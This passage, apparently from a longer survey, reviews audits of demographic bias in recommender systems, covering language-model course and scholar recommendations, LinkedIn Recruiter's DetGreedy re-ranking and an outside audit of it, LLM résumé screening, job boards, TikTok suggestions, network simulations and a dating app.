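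This audit measured whether the quality of recommendations depended on the student's gender, rather than the gender of anyone recommended. The researchers sorted each student's interests and recommended programs into five broad subjects. They scored the fit by dividing the number of subjects the two lists shared by the number of different subjects across both, so a score of 1 is a perfect fit.

| Student | Gemma | Llama | Mistral |
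|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Woman | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Transgender | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

All three models gave men the best fit. Women and transgender students received more suggestions in social policy, even when the prompt described a strong engineering background. The exact size of the gaps is less certain. Each gender appeared equally often in each economic class, so averaging the scores by gender or by class should give the same overall result, but for Llama the two averages are 0.70 and 0.63. That difference is two-thirds as large as Llama's gap between men and women. The profiles also treat "transgender" as an alternative to "male" and "female", although many transgender people are women or men.

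Removing a user's name and stated gender would not always prevent such differences, because in languages such as Italian, the ending of an adjective can reveal the speaker's gender. *Beyond Names* (Benedetto, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) investigates how these grammatical markers bias educational recommendations.

*From Interests to Insights* (Van Deventer, Mills and Evrard, 2024) reports a paired-profile test of a course recommender the researchers were developing at the University of Michigan. GPT-3.5-turbo first turns the student's request into a description of an ideal course. The system then retrieves the 50 courses with the most similar descriptions, and GPT-4o recommends ten of them. The researchers submitted pairs of requests that differed in one word, such as "I am a man interested in machine learning" and the same sentence with "woman", and ran 100 trials for each comparison. The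 table gives approximate rates, read from the paper's charts.

| Course | Comparison | Recommendation rates |
|---|---|---|
| EECS 445, introduction to machine learning | All comparisons | 100% for everyone |
| EECS 551, mathematical methods | Woman / man | 90% / 0% |
| EECS 492, concepts of artificial intelligence | Woman / man | 10% / 85% |
| EECS 504, computer vision | White / Black | 80% / 0% |

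The top three courses were the same for every group, but the rest of the list could change sharply. Van Deventer and colleagues doubt that social stereotypes explain this, because the more mathematical course was recommended to women. They suggest that some courses fit the request only moderately well, so any small change in wording can add or remove them.

That explanation is plausible, but the direction of the difference does not rule out an effect of gender or race, because models can treat groups differently without following familiar human biases. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) found that models rated African American female students 0.37 points higher than an unspecified student in college counseling, the opposite of a documented human tendency to underestimate African American students.

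A better test would add pairs that differ in an irrelevant word, such as "left-handed" and "right-handed". If the courses changed just as much, general sensitivity to wording would be the more likely cause. The test should also vary the rest of the request. Repeating one sentence 100 times shows how reliably the system responds to that sentence, but not whether women and men would see different courses if they phrased their requests in many different ways. Whatever the cause, a woman who used the tested wording would probably have missed a course that a man would have seen.

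### Scholars whom chatbots recommend

A student looking for a supervisor or role model might ask a chatbot to name researchers. *Who Gets Recommended?*, discussed earlier, tested recommendations of important papers and scholars in four areas of artificial intelligence. Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025) asked models to name physicists in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, and Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026) extended that work to more models in a sequel with the same main title. All three audits inferred gender and race or ethnicity from names and measured how each group was represented.

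| Audit | Models | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| *Who Gets Recommended?* | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, GLM-4 | About 50 important scholars in each field, chosen by the researchers |
| Barolo and colleagues | Llama 3 (8B, 70B), Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B), Gemma 2 9B, Mixtral 8x7B | Authors in American Physical Society (APS) journals |
| Espín-Noboa and Méndez | DeepSeek V3.1 and R1; Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro; Gemma 3 (12B, 27B); GPT-OSS (20B, 120B); Grok 4 Fast; Llama 3.1 (70B, 405B), 3.3 (8B, 70B), 4 Scout and 4 Maverick; Mistral Small 3.2 and Medium 3; Qwen3 (8B, 14B, 30B, 32B, 235B) | Authors in APS journals |

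*Who Gets Recommended?* found no significant difference from its benchmark in gender, race or country. This is limited evidence of equal treatment, because only large differences would be statistically significant in small samples. For example, if women make up about 20% of two lists of 50 people, their shares have to differ by roughly 16 percentage points. The race labels were also unreliable, agreeing moderately well with one alternative labeling tool and poorly with another. Only 15% of GPT-4o's recommended papers and 20% of Claude's counted as correct.

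By contrast, Barolo and colleagues found that all six models overrepresented white scholars and underrepresented Asian scholars, the largest group among APS authors. Men were also somewhat overrepresented. When asked for the five most influential physicists, four of the models named only men. The two audits covered different fields and models, but their benchmarks may explain part of the disagreement, since the most famous scholars may differ demographically from authors as a whole.

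In a task close to a request for a role model, Barolo and colleagues gave the models a person's name and asked for a "statistical twin", a physicist with a similar academic profile. Both 70B Llama models tended to overrepresent women when the named person was a woman. All the Llama models suggested scholars with Latino names as twins for a little-known physicist with a Spanish name. When asked for a physicist like Kamala Harris, Llama 3.1 70B returned women of color in influential positions. The models matched the gender or ethnicity of the person named in the request, not the user's. They were less accurate on this task, so some of the twins they suggested may not exist.

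Users can ask for a different mix, and Espín-Noboa and Méndez tested what happens when they do. The researchers measured diversity, which is highest when all groups have equal shares, and parity, which compares the list with the benchmark:

parity = 1 − ½ Σ |group's share of the list − group's share of the benchmark|

The table shows how the two measures work with two groups and a benchmark that is 20% women.

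| Women in the list | Parity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| 20% | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 30% | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 0 |

A list with no women has higher parity than one with equal numbers of women and men, so neither measure is enough by itself. Parity also doesn't distinguish over-representation from under-representation, so lists with 10% and 30% women get the same score.

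When the prompt asked for a balanced list of 100 physicists, gender diversity rose and parity changed little, but a smaller share of the names belonged to real APS authors. This share fell most when the prompt asked only for women. The diversity and parity scores count only names that match a real author, so a user may see more women than the scores include, some of whom may be invented. Giving the two Gemini models web search did not reduce accuracy and sometimes improved it slightly, but the lists became less diverse in gender and ethnicity. Espín-Noboa and Méndez recommend suggesting names, checking them against a database and providing sources in separate steps, so that errors are easier to trace.

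The user's circumstances can also affect which scholars a model recommends. A third *Whose Name Comes Up?* paper (2026), by Sanchez-Guzman, Eberhard and colleagues, tested 43 models in six disciplines and varied the user's language, location and role. Prompts from South Africa produced less accurate lists, while prompts from Japan produced accurate but similar lists dominated by highly productive scholars. The same design could measure demographic match if the prompts also varied the user's gender and race. The auditor would then compare the share of women among scholars recommended to women with the share among those recommended to men, and do the same for each racial group.

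## Auditing recommendations in hiring

Audits of systems that recommend job candidates usually measure group representation and seldom check whether candidates share the recruiter's gender or race. Such a match may help the person who reads the list on a mentoring site, but in hiring the candidates have the most at stake, and their chances should not depend on who is searching. Suppose 70% of a site's recruiters are women and half of its candidates are. If all recruiters saw only candidates of their own gender, women would make up 70% of recommendations, and an employer whose recruiters were all men would never see a woman. Such a policy would also raise problems under employment law, which a later section covers.

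Employers themselves may want representative lists. Geyik and colleagues report that LinkedIn's customers were keen to find diverse candidates, and argue that a recruiter who has learned the gender mix of a talent pool should see the same mix at the top of the search results.

### How DetGreedy re-ranks candidates

LinkedIn Recruiter lets employers search for candidates and ranks them by the likelihood of a successful hire. LinkedIn then added a re-ranking algorithm called DetGreedy, which makes the results reflect the gender mix of everyone who matches the search. Geyik and colleagues run it last so that it works with any scoring model, and because other late steps, such as removing people who already work at the recruiter's company, could otherwise upset the gender balance.

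DetGreedy fills the list one place at a time. At place k, it multiplies k by each group's benchmark share. Rounding down gives the fewest members the group should have by that place, and rounding up gives the most. The algorithm then follows two rules:

1. If any group would fall below its minimum, add the highest-scoring remaining candidate from the groups in that position.
2. Otherwise, add the highest-scoring remaining candidate from the groups that have not reached their maximum.

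Suppose a candidate pool is 60% men and 40% women. The top five men score 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.88 and 0.85, and the top two women score 0.80 and 0.78.

| Place | Fewest and most women allowed | Women already listed | Candidate added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | Man, 0.95 |
| 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 | Man, 0.92 |
| 3 | 1 to 2 | 0 | Woman, 0.80 |
| 4 | 1 to 2 | 1 | Man, 0.90 |
| 5 | 2 to 2 | 1 | Woman, 0.78 |

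Sorting by score alone would have put five men first. DetGreedy includes women, but because their scores are lower, it adds each one at the last place that still meets the required minimum. Over 25 places, women would hold ten, matching their 40% share of the candidates, but would get only 36% of the exposure under logarithmic weights. In a field where 19% of the candidates are women, the same rule could give all of the first five places to men.

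DetGreedy always meets its minimums for two or three groups, as long as no group runs out of candidates. It can fail with four, the number you get by combining two genders with two races. Suppose a pool is 40% white men, 25% white women, 25% Black men and 10% Black women, and the first three places go to a white man, a Black woman and another white man. The minimums require both a white woman and a Black man by the fourth place, but only one of them can have it. Geyik and colleagues also designed an algorithm that can revise its earlier choices and always meets the minimums, but in simulations it moved high-scoring candidates further down. LinkedIn chose DetGreedy for gender partly because it was simple to implement.

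### LinkedIn's own test

For three weeks in 2018, LinkedIn gave a random half of its Recruiter users the re-ranked results. The experiment covered hundreds of thousands of users.

| Measure | Ranked by score | Re-ranked by DetGreedy |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that met the minimum for each gender at every place | 33% | 95% |
| Average MinSkew@100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |

The change in MinSkew@100 means the most underrepresented group rose from about 77% to about 99% of its benchmark share. Neither the number of messages recruiters sent nor the number candidates accepted changed significantly. LinkedIn then introduced DetGreedy for all Recruiter users.

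DetGreedy is designed to push skew toward zero, so the result confirms that it worked. Message totals stayed steady, which suggests that recruiters found the new lists about as useful as the old ones. But the published figures do not separate messages or hires by gender, so they cannot show whether women benefited from ranking higher.

### What an outside audit found

In November 2025, Behzad and colleagues published what they believe is the first independent audit of LinkedIn Recruiter's search tool. A full Recruiter account requires an established company, a meeting with LinkedIn and many thousands of dollars a year, so they used Recruiter Lite, which costs $170 a month. Recruiter Lite identifies only people within three steps of the account owner in LinkedIn's network, a group the researchers estimate at 4.5 million. Anyone further away appears as an anonymous "LinkedIn Member". The account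 also limits users to 1,000 results per search and 2,000 candidates a day.

The researchers collected about 26,000 candidates from 78 searches. For 40 searches, they used a single job title in the New York area, such as "civil engineer", and recorded the first 200 results. The other 38 searches combined titles and skills from real job advertisements and were narrow enough to return a complete pool of candidates. In 12 of these 38 searches, LinkedIn hid less than about 1% of the pool, which makes them the most reliable for measuring skew. Eleven of the 12 were for jobs in technology, data or digital design, so they provide little evidence about other fields.

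Women were underrepresented in the first 25 places of nearly every detailed search analyzed, but the gap mostly disappeared after about place 75. Across 72 searches with less than 15% of candidates hidden, the average MinSkew was −0.360 in the top 25 and −0.213 in the top 100, both significantly below the −0.011 that LinkedIn had reported.

If women make up 40% of a pool, a skew of −0.213 means about 32 of the first 100 candidates are women. DetGreedy would have included at least 40. LinkedIn may have changed its algorithm since 2019, or may be balancing a pool that includes the hidden candidates. Errors in the gender labels could also contribute to the gap.

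Random lists also have negative skew, so failing to match LinkedIn's figure does not prove that the system moves women down the ranking. The table compares women's average skew in the real results with their average skew when the same candidates are in random order.

| Order of candidates | Top 25 | Top 50 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, job-title searches | −0.253 | −0.111 | −0.104 |
| LinkedIn, detailed searches | −0.144 | −0.095 | −0.090 |
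| Random, all searches | −0.105 | −0.089 | −0.072 |

Women were clearly underrepresented in the top 25 of the job-title searches. In the detailed searches, women's skew was only slightly worse than in random order, and the results varied widely from search to search. However, men's average skew in the top 25 of those searches was +0.040, compared with −0.064 in random order, which also suggests that the ranking favored men.

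Behzad and colleagues think LinkedIn probably still re-ranks candidates by demographics in some way, because the gaps shrink further down the lists. This is weak evidence, since any list comes to resemble its pool as it gets longer. Six of the eight searches they designed to have almost no hidden candidates returned between 111 and 166 people, so the first 75 places held 45% to 68% of the pool. A small difference in scores would also produce gaps that shrink further down the list. If women make up 40% of a large pool and their scores average 0.2 standard deviations below men's, they will make up about 30% of the top 5% and 34% of the top 25%.

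The underrepresented gender varied by occupation. Relative to national workforce figures, women were underrepresented among the top search results for software developers and construction managers, while men were underrepresented among those for interior designers and human resources managers.

The race results, which compare white candidates with everyone else, were inconclusive. In nearly all the job-title searches, white candidates' share of places was smaller than their share of the national workforce, but New York's workforce may have a different racial makeup. The researchers found no consistent pattern in the detailed searches with almost no hidden candidates.

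### Dropping out of the results

A recruiter may repeat a search over several days, so candidates benefit from staying near the top. Behzad and colleagues ran many of their searches on five consecutive days and calculated

churn = members of a group who left the top k / members who were there at the start

The table shows average churn for women and men.

| Searches | Days between lists | Top 25, women / men | Top 50, women / men |
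|---|---|---|---|
| Job title | 1 | 39% / 34% | 25% / 21% |
| Job title | 4 | 81% / 73% | 55% / 47% |
| Detailed | 1 | 45% / 38% | 26% / 26% |
| Detailed | 4 | 71% / 66% | 39% / 41% |

After adjusting for the number of days, women dropped out of the top 25 an estimated 7.1 percentage points more often than men, and out of the top 50 an estimated 3.7 points more often. The paper's main text gives about seven points for both. The gap in the top 50 seems to come mainly from the job-title searches. Women and men did not differ significantly in the top 75 or 100, and the two racial groups did not differ significantly at any list length.

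The auditors could not tell whether people disappeared from the top 25 because they had found jobs or because LinkedIn had reordered the list. Small changes in score would also push women out more often than men if the women in the top 25 tend to rank near the bottom of it.

The audit had other limitations. A Recruiter Lite account does not show who is looking for work, and the researchers did not imitate how recruiters refine a search after seeing the first results. They never saw LinkedIn's "diversity nudge", which is supposed to warn recruiters when a group is underrepresented. They also tried to create artificial candidates for a controlled test, but LinkedIn's spam detection and identity checks interfered. They ask LinkedIn to provide test profiles that real recruiters cannot see, which would let auditors change a candidate's gender and nothing else.

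Behzad and colleagues worked without LinkedIn's permission or knowledge, and their paper includes no response from the company.

### Whether balanced lists change whom employers choose

Ranking a woman higher in a list of candidates benefits her only if employers respond. In *What You See Is What You Get?*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2019) asked more than 4,900 online workers to choose candidates for 14 professions. Each participant saw eight invented profiles and ranked the best four to recommend to a friend. The researchers assigned names and pronouns at random, so the women and men were equally qualified on average.

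When half the profiles were of women, participants showed no significant gender preference in ten of the professions. Women made up 50% of the plumbers they chose, although women are 3.5% of plumbers in the United States. This suggests that a shortage of women candidates, rather than employers' preferences, may explain some of the imbalance in such jobs. But only 100 people judged each balanced list, so the experiment could have missed a preference of less than about four percentage points.

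In the other four professions, women made up 60% of the obstetrician-gynecologists (OB-GYNs) whom participants chose, 58% of the nannies, 47% of the urologists and 45% of the dermatologists. Changing the proportion of women on the list did not remove the preference for women as OB-GYNs and nannies.

Peng and colleagues report that these preferences disappeared when they counted only first choices, and suggest that people are more objective when they have to pick one person. For OB-GYNs, though, women were 59% of first choices, almost the same as their share of all choices. The preference probably remained, but 100 first choices were too few for it to be statistically significant.

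The preference for women as OB-GYNs and nannies came mainly from women participants. In some other professions, women and men had opposite preferences that canceled out in the average. An audit of hiring decisions should therefore record the recruiter's gender, even though the goal is not to match candidates to recruiters by gender, because recruiters may favor candidates of their own gender when choosing from a gender-balanced list.

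Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, tested DetGreedy itself. They took three lists of ten workers from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. Each list had three women, mostly in the bottom half, so re-ranking could move them up. The 1,079 participants, who were also online workers, chose four people for each of three jobs. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see TaskRabbit's order, a random order or DetGreedy's order with a target of 42% women. The table shows the percentage of women among the people participants chose.

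| Job and choices counted | TaskRabbit's order | Random order | DetGreedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving, first choice | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% |
| Moving, all four choices | 23.3% | 27.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing, first choice | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% |
| Event staffing, all four choices | 29.9% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
| Shopping, first choice | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Shopping, all four choices | 28.5% | 31.3% | 32.9% |

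DetGreedy had a large effect on who came first but a smaller effect on who made the final four. Participants could see all ten workers on one page, so the order mattered less than it would on a site with hundreds of results. Random order also produced much of the improvement, which is unsurprising because the researchers had chosen lists that ranked women low.

The effect also depended on the workers' records. In one list, the women had completed far fewer tasks than most of the men, and DetGreedy raised the women's share of choices for moving jobs only from 16.5% to 18.4%. In another list, nobody had completed more than two tasks, and the women's share rose from 11.9% to 21.6%. In the third list, where the women's records were strong, DetGreedy slightly reduced their share of event-staffing choices, from 49.2% to 46.9%.

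To see whether re-ranking helps a minority of either gender, Sühr and colleagues swapped the workers' genders, so that the minority in each list was three men. In TaskRabbit's order, participants chose the minority for moving jobs more often when it was men (26.2%) than when it was women (23.3%). For shopping, they chose the minority more often when it was women. Some participants said they had deliberately favored one gender for one job and compensated for it in another.

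Neither experiment involved real hiring. Sühr and colleagues also gave all the workers common white names, so their results say nothing about race.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) studied professional recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. For each vacancy, recruiters first see a list of recommended candidates, which they can use or ignore before searching a database of more than 180,000 CVs themselves. The study covered 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025 and measured whether recruiters were equally likely to view, click on or contact qualified women and men.

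Recruiters who searched by themselves produced lists that were fairer by gender than the recommender's. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the recommendations first and then searched for more people. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs and gender, so recruiters could not easily have balanced their lists on purpose, which some of Sühr and colleagues' participants tried to do. They may instead have considered a wider range of people than the algorithm did.

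Recruiters decided when to use the recommendations, often based on the industry or how hard the job seemed to fill, so the study was not randomized and the vacancies in each group may have differed. About 23% of the CVs had no gender label. Kaya and Bogers cite research in which experienced recruiters made less effort when they had a better AI system, so human review will not always improve a list.

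### Language models that assess candidates

Some employers now use language models to screen applications, and the direction of the models' bias varies. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared identical résumés with women's and men's names. Some models were up to three times as likely to hire the women and rated them better qualified, yet recommended paying them less, in some cases about 89 cents for every dollar recommended for a man. An audit that counted only the women selected would miss this pay gap.

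The wording of the job advertisement can also change the result. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six downloadable models, including Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1. When an advertisement used "agentic" language, which stresses traits such as ambition and independence, the models gave women lower scores. "Communal" language, which stresses cooperation, partly reversed this. Wording that subtly signals exclusion had a stronger effect on the scores of non-white candidates. On a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means complete separation, the effect was 0.31 for agentic language and gender, and 0.65 to 0.76 for exclusionary language and race.

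The main cause was an explicit label stating the candidate's gender or race. Real applications often lack such a label, so the effects may be smaller when the only cue is a name.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) uses a stricter paired design, with 24,024 pairs of résumés for each model that differ in whether the candidate is Black or white. It measures

callback gap = P(yes | white) − P(yes | Black)

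where "yes" means that the model would invite the candidate to an interview. This gap does not translate directly into group representation in a ranked list. A model could say yes to every qualified candidate, for a gap of zero, and still rank all the white candidates first. An auditor who wants to know how a model would affect a recruiter's shortlist should have it rank a whole pool, swap the names and compare the two top 25s.

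### Recommending jobs to women and men

When a site recommends jobs to candidates, auditors check whether the recommendations depend on the candidate's gender, because the candidate is the user and the list contains no people to match or represent. In *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, Zhang and Kuhn (2025) ran a paired-profile test on China's four largest job boards. They created 1,120 pairs of job seekers who had the same qualifications and wanted the same kind of job in the same city, but differed in gender and name. These profiles received 177,320 recommendations between July 2020 and April 2021.

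On average, 87.6% of the jobs recommended to the woman and the man in a pair were the same. The table shows two ways of reporting the differences.

| Jobs recommended to women, compared with men | Jobs shown to only one of the pair | All recommended jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 1.5% lower | 0.2% lower |
| Experience required | 7.2% less | 0.9% less |
| Share from firms with at least 1,000 employees | 2.7 points lower | 0.3 points lower |
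| Stereotypically female content | 0.58 standard deviations more | 0.07 more |
| Stereotypically male content | 0.13 standard deviations less | 0.02 less |

The first column looks worse because it leaves out the shared jobs, which contribute nothing to the gap. If d is the share of each list that is unique to one person,

gap across all jobs = d × gap among unique jobs

Here d is 12.4%, so each figure in the second column is about an eighth of the one in the first. The first column shows what kinds of job the system swaps when it treats women and men differently. The second shows the effect on a typical user's whole list and is the better summary of how much gender matters.

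The job advertisements shown to women and men differed most in stereotypically female content. Zhang and Kuhn scored 172 common words and phrases for gender stereotypes, using published word lists, two surveys and ChatGPT. Women saw more advertisements that mentioned patience, flexible hours, parental leave or physical appearance, while men saw more that mentioned leadership, overtime or night work.

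Most of these gaps appeared as soon as the researchers published the profiles, before the job seekers had applied for any jobs or recruiters had seen the profiles. The job boards must therefore have been using the stated gender, or possibly the name. China permits recommenders to use gender this way.

The lists then became less alike. The share of jobs unique to one person rose from 9.7% at the start to 12.2% two weeks later, when the only new information was how recruiters had reacted to the profiles, and to 17.6% by the final round. Some of this difference may be chance, since job boards often spread vacancies among similar users, and even two identical men might see different lists. But chance would not explain why the gap in stereotypically female content more than doubled, from about 0.04 to over 0.10 standard deviations.

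The gaps could be larger or smaller for real users. The artificial job seekers always applied for the top ten recommendations, whereas a real woman could ignore stereotypical jobs and might then see fewer of them. The test also compared job seekers who wanted the same narrow type of job, so it could not detect a job board steering women and men toward different occupations.

Zhang and Kuhn point out that using gender to guess who wants flexible hours may help women with typical preferences, but makes it harder for everyone else to find suitable jobs. They suggest that job boards instead ask users what they want.

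## Auditing recommendations on social media and dating apps

In February 2020, Marc Faddoul, an artificial intelligence researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, opened a new TikTok account and followed a few people. TikTok then suggested accounts with profile pictures much like theirs. According to Vox's *There's something strange about TikTok recommendations* (2020), following a young-looking blond woman led to suggestions of more young-looking blond women, following a Black man led to more Black men, and following a white man with a beard led to more white men with beards.

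Faddoul compared the suggested accounts with the account he had followed rather than with himself, so he did not measure demographic match. But if users mostly follow people of their own race, suggestions that resemble those people will also match the users.

Journalists at Recode, Vox's technology site, repeated some of his searches and got similar results. When they followed other accounts at random, the suggestions tended to share an interest, such as Broadway musicals or pets, and many did not physically resemble the account followed. At least one other person tried the experiment and could not reproduce the results.

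### How following habits can sort accounts by race

TikTok said it could not reproduce Faddoul's results either. It said the system bases its suggestions on users' behavior, so if people who follow account A also tend to follow account B, it suggests B to anyone who follows A. Faddoul accepted this was possible but thought it more likely that the system was extracting features from the profile pictures.

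Users' behavior alone can lead a system to recommend creators of the same race as those a user already follows. Suppose there are 1,000 users, half Black and half white, and each creator attracts 20% of the users of their own race and 5% of the others. Every creator then has 125 followers. If users' choices are otherwise independent, about 21 of a Black creator's followers also follow any other given Black creator, but only ten follow any given white creator. A system that ranks accounts by this overlap will put Black creators at the top of the list, although it has no data on race and all the creators are equally popular. The list may contain only Black creators, even though their overlap is only about twice that of white creators. The same could happen with hair color or beards if they are associated with a genre that has its own fans.

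To check whether the resemblance is real, an auditor would randomly choose accounts from each group and follow each one from a separate new account. Annotators would then label the suggested profile pictures without knowing whom the auditor had followed. As with the chance-adjusted match rate, the auditor would need to compare the results with a baseline, such as each group's share of all the accounts TikTok suggests to new users.

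Finding the cause requires an experiment. The auditor could recruit creators and ask a random half to replace their profile pictures with ones that look quite different. Their followers would stay the same, at least at first. If the platform began suggesting accounts alongside these creators whose pictures resembled the new ones, the system would be using the images. If the suggestions did not change, overlapping followers would be the better explanation. Morosini and colleagues' experiment with AI-run accounts on X shows that auditors can now run controlled tests on hundreds of accounts.

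Platforms have more data than outsiders but may still lack race labels. *County-level Algorithmic Audit of Racial Bias in Twitter's Home Timeline* (2022) instead compared US counties, testing whether a county's racial makeup was related to the share of its users whose visibility the ranking algorithm amplified. This method avoids assigning a race to anyone, but it cannot show which users within a county benefit. If posts from counties with many Black residents get extra visibility, the benefit could still go mainly to white users there.

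### How group size and homophily affect minority visibility

Following one account shows what a recommender does at a single moment, so researchers have mostly used simulations to study what happens when people accept its suggestions and it learns from the new links. *Link recommendations* (Ferrara, Karimi and colleagues, 2022) measures minority visibility as the minority's share of the top 10% of accounts by PageRank. An account's PageRank is higher if other accounts with a high PageRank link to it. This measures group representation, with the minority's share of the network as the benchmark.

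Each simulated network had 1,000 people, 30% of them in the minority, and about 30 links per person. Each group's homophily ranged from 0 to 1. At 0.8, members are four times as likely to link to someone in their own group as to an equally popular outsider. At 0.5 they have no preference, and below that they prefer outsiders. In each of 30 rounds, everyone accepted one suggestion and dropped one existing link at random, so the recommender added about as many links in total as the network had at the start.

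Four of the five recommenders reduced the minority's visibility more often than they increased it. Three of these gave similar results: one that suggests friends of friends, one based on Twitter's "Who to Follow", and one that takes random walks through the network from the user's account. Their effects depended on the two groups' preferences.

| Minority's homophily | Majority's homophily | Minority's visibility under these three recommenders |
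|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | Fell |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | Changed little |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | Changed little |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | Fell |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | Could rise |

The recommender that suggests people who follow the same accounts as the user caused the largest swings in both directions. Node2Vec was the most balanced. It gives each person an embedding based on their position in the network and suggests people with embeddings similar to the user's. It was also the only recommender that did not direct more and more links to people who were already popular.

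When the majority preferred members of the other group, large minorities generally lost less visibility than small ones. When both groups preferred their own members, the three similar recommenders reduced the visibility of large minorities, while Node2Vec and the shared-follows recommender increased it.

More matching did not reliably make the minority more visible. When both groups preferred to link to the other group, the three similar recommenders increased the share of minority members' links that went to other minority members, but the minority became less visible. When both groups strongly preferred their own members, Node2Vec and the shared-follows recommender increased links within each group, which made the network more segregated.

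These results seem to conflict with those of Fabbri and colleagues, who found that a minority gained exposure even when both groups were homophilic. The two studies define homophily differently, which probably explains much of the disagreement. If everyone makes the same number of links,

minority's share of links received = s × w + (1 − s) × (1 − v)

where s is the minority's share of the population, w is the share of its links that stay inside the group, and v is the same share for the majority.

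Suppose a minority of 30% and a majority of 70% start out equally popular, and both have a homophily of 0.8 on the scale that Ferrara and colleagues use. Minority members have fewer people of their own group to link to, so only 63% of their links stay within the group, compared with 90% for the majority. The minority receives 26% of all links, less than its share of the population. Fabbri and colleagues built a network with two homophilic groups in which 90% of each group's links stayed within the group, so the minority received 34%. The recommenders therefore started from opposite imbalances. To predict what will happen on a real platform, an auditor needs to count the links between the groups in each direction, not just establish that both groups are homophilic.

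The timing of an audit can also affect its result. In simulations by Fabbri and colleagues, collaborative filtering increased a homophilic minority's exposure quickly and then leveled off, while a random-walk method was still increasing it after 20 rounds. Measuring only a group's total exposure can also miss how few of its members benefit. In one network of 500,000 users, a homophilic minority had 50,000 members (10%). After five rounds, the 1% of those members with the most followers, about 500 people, were getting more than 75% of the group's exposure.

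The simulations by Ferrara and colleagues are further from a real platform, because their networks were entirely artificial and everyone accepted the top suggestion.

### Why equal exposure can leave unequal networks

If a recommender gives one group too little exposure, one remedy is to make exposure proportional in every list. In *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems* (2022), Akpinar, Nandy and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and LinkedIn tested whether this would also equalize the number of connections people have.

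One simulation followed 1,000 members, 65% of them in the majority, over 2,500 time steps. Each recommendation list suggested 20 people. Two people were more likely to connect if the viewer had a large network, if they had many connections in common, or if they had similar characteristics. Members with larger networks also received lists more often. Majority members started with 30% more connections on average. Without any intervention, the gap grew to 60%, and the majority got 75.5% of the exposure.

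Balancing the lists cut the majority's share of exposure to 66.3%, close to its 65% share of the population. The gap in network size still grew, but more slowly. By the end, the average minority member had only about two more connections than without the intervention.

Proportional exposure can still leave one group with fewer connections. Suppose a site has 60 majority members and 40 minority members, and every list has ten names, six from the majority and four from the minority, so exposure is proportional. Viewers connect with half of the people suggested from their own group and a quarter of those from the other group. A majority viewer makes 0.5 × 6 + 0.25 × 4 = 4 connections from a list, and a minority viewer makes 0.25 × 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.5. Each connection also adds one to the other person's network. The table shows the average number of connections gained, including those other people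 start.

| Rule for each list | How often members look | Majority member gains | Minority member gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional exposure | Everyone once | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| Proportional exposure | Majority twice, minority once | 15.0 | 8.5 |
| Proportional expected connections | Everyone once | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Proportional expected connections | Majority twice, minority once | 12.7 | 8.7 |

Proportional exposure controls who appears in recommendation lists, but not how often people look at the lists or whom they accept. Majority members gain more even when everyone looks once, and much more when they look twice. In the simulation, their larger networks bring them more lists, which widens the gap further.

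The last two rows show results for a stricter rule that Akpinar and colleagues also tested. It selects names so that 60% of the connections expected from each list go to majority members and 40% to minority members. This equalizes the connections people gain by being recommended, but not those they gain as viewers. In the full simulation, the majority's share of connections gained by being recommended was 65.4%, almost exactly its share of the population. Including connections gained as viewers raised its share to 68.7%, and the gap in network size still grew.

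Akpinar and colleagues also analyzed a simpler model in which everyone joins the network by making exactly one connection, so no one gains by looking at more lists. With proportional exposure, the minority's long-run share of all connections, counting both people in each pair, is

α = ½ [r + r × q₁ + (1 − r) × q₀]

where r is the minority's share of the population, and q₁ and q₀ are the chances that a new minority or majority member connects to someone in the minority. If the minority is 35% of the population and both groups prefer their own members by seven to three, q₁ is 0.56, q₀ is 0.19 and α is 33.3%. Majority members then have networks about 8% larger, compared with about 13% without the intervention. Proportional exposure therefore helps, but leaves more than half of the gap.

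Akpinar and colleagues show that a system can eliminate the gap in this simpler model by adjusting its recommendations as the groups' shares of connections change. An easier solution would be to allow connections only within each group, so every recommendation would be a demographic match. The groups would then have equally large networks on average but no contact with each other, which they reject as undesirable.

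The size of these effects depends on the simulation's assumptions. On a real site, people with very large networks might stop looking at suggestions, which would weaken the feedback. An audit should therefore record how often each group views its suggestions and how many connections it makes, as well as its exposure.

### Whose preferences a dating app follows

A dating app may match people by race because users set a filter or because it infers a preference from the profiles they like. It may also apply a default based on other people's behavior until it has more data on a new user. All three could produce the same match rates, but only a filter shows that the user asked to be matched by race.

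In 2016, BuzzFeed News reported that the app Coffee Meets Bagel, which then sent users one suggestion a day, was matching people by ethnicity even if they had selected "no preference". An Arab woman who had chosen that option noticed that all the men it suggested appeared to be Arab or Muslim, judging by their names and photographs. When she complained, customer service replied that the app treated "no preference" as not caring about ethnicity, so it could send her the same ethnicity every day. It would choose people who strongly preferred her ethnicity, because its data showed that users who stated no preference still tended to prefer their own group.

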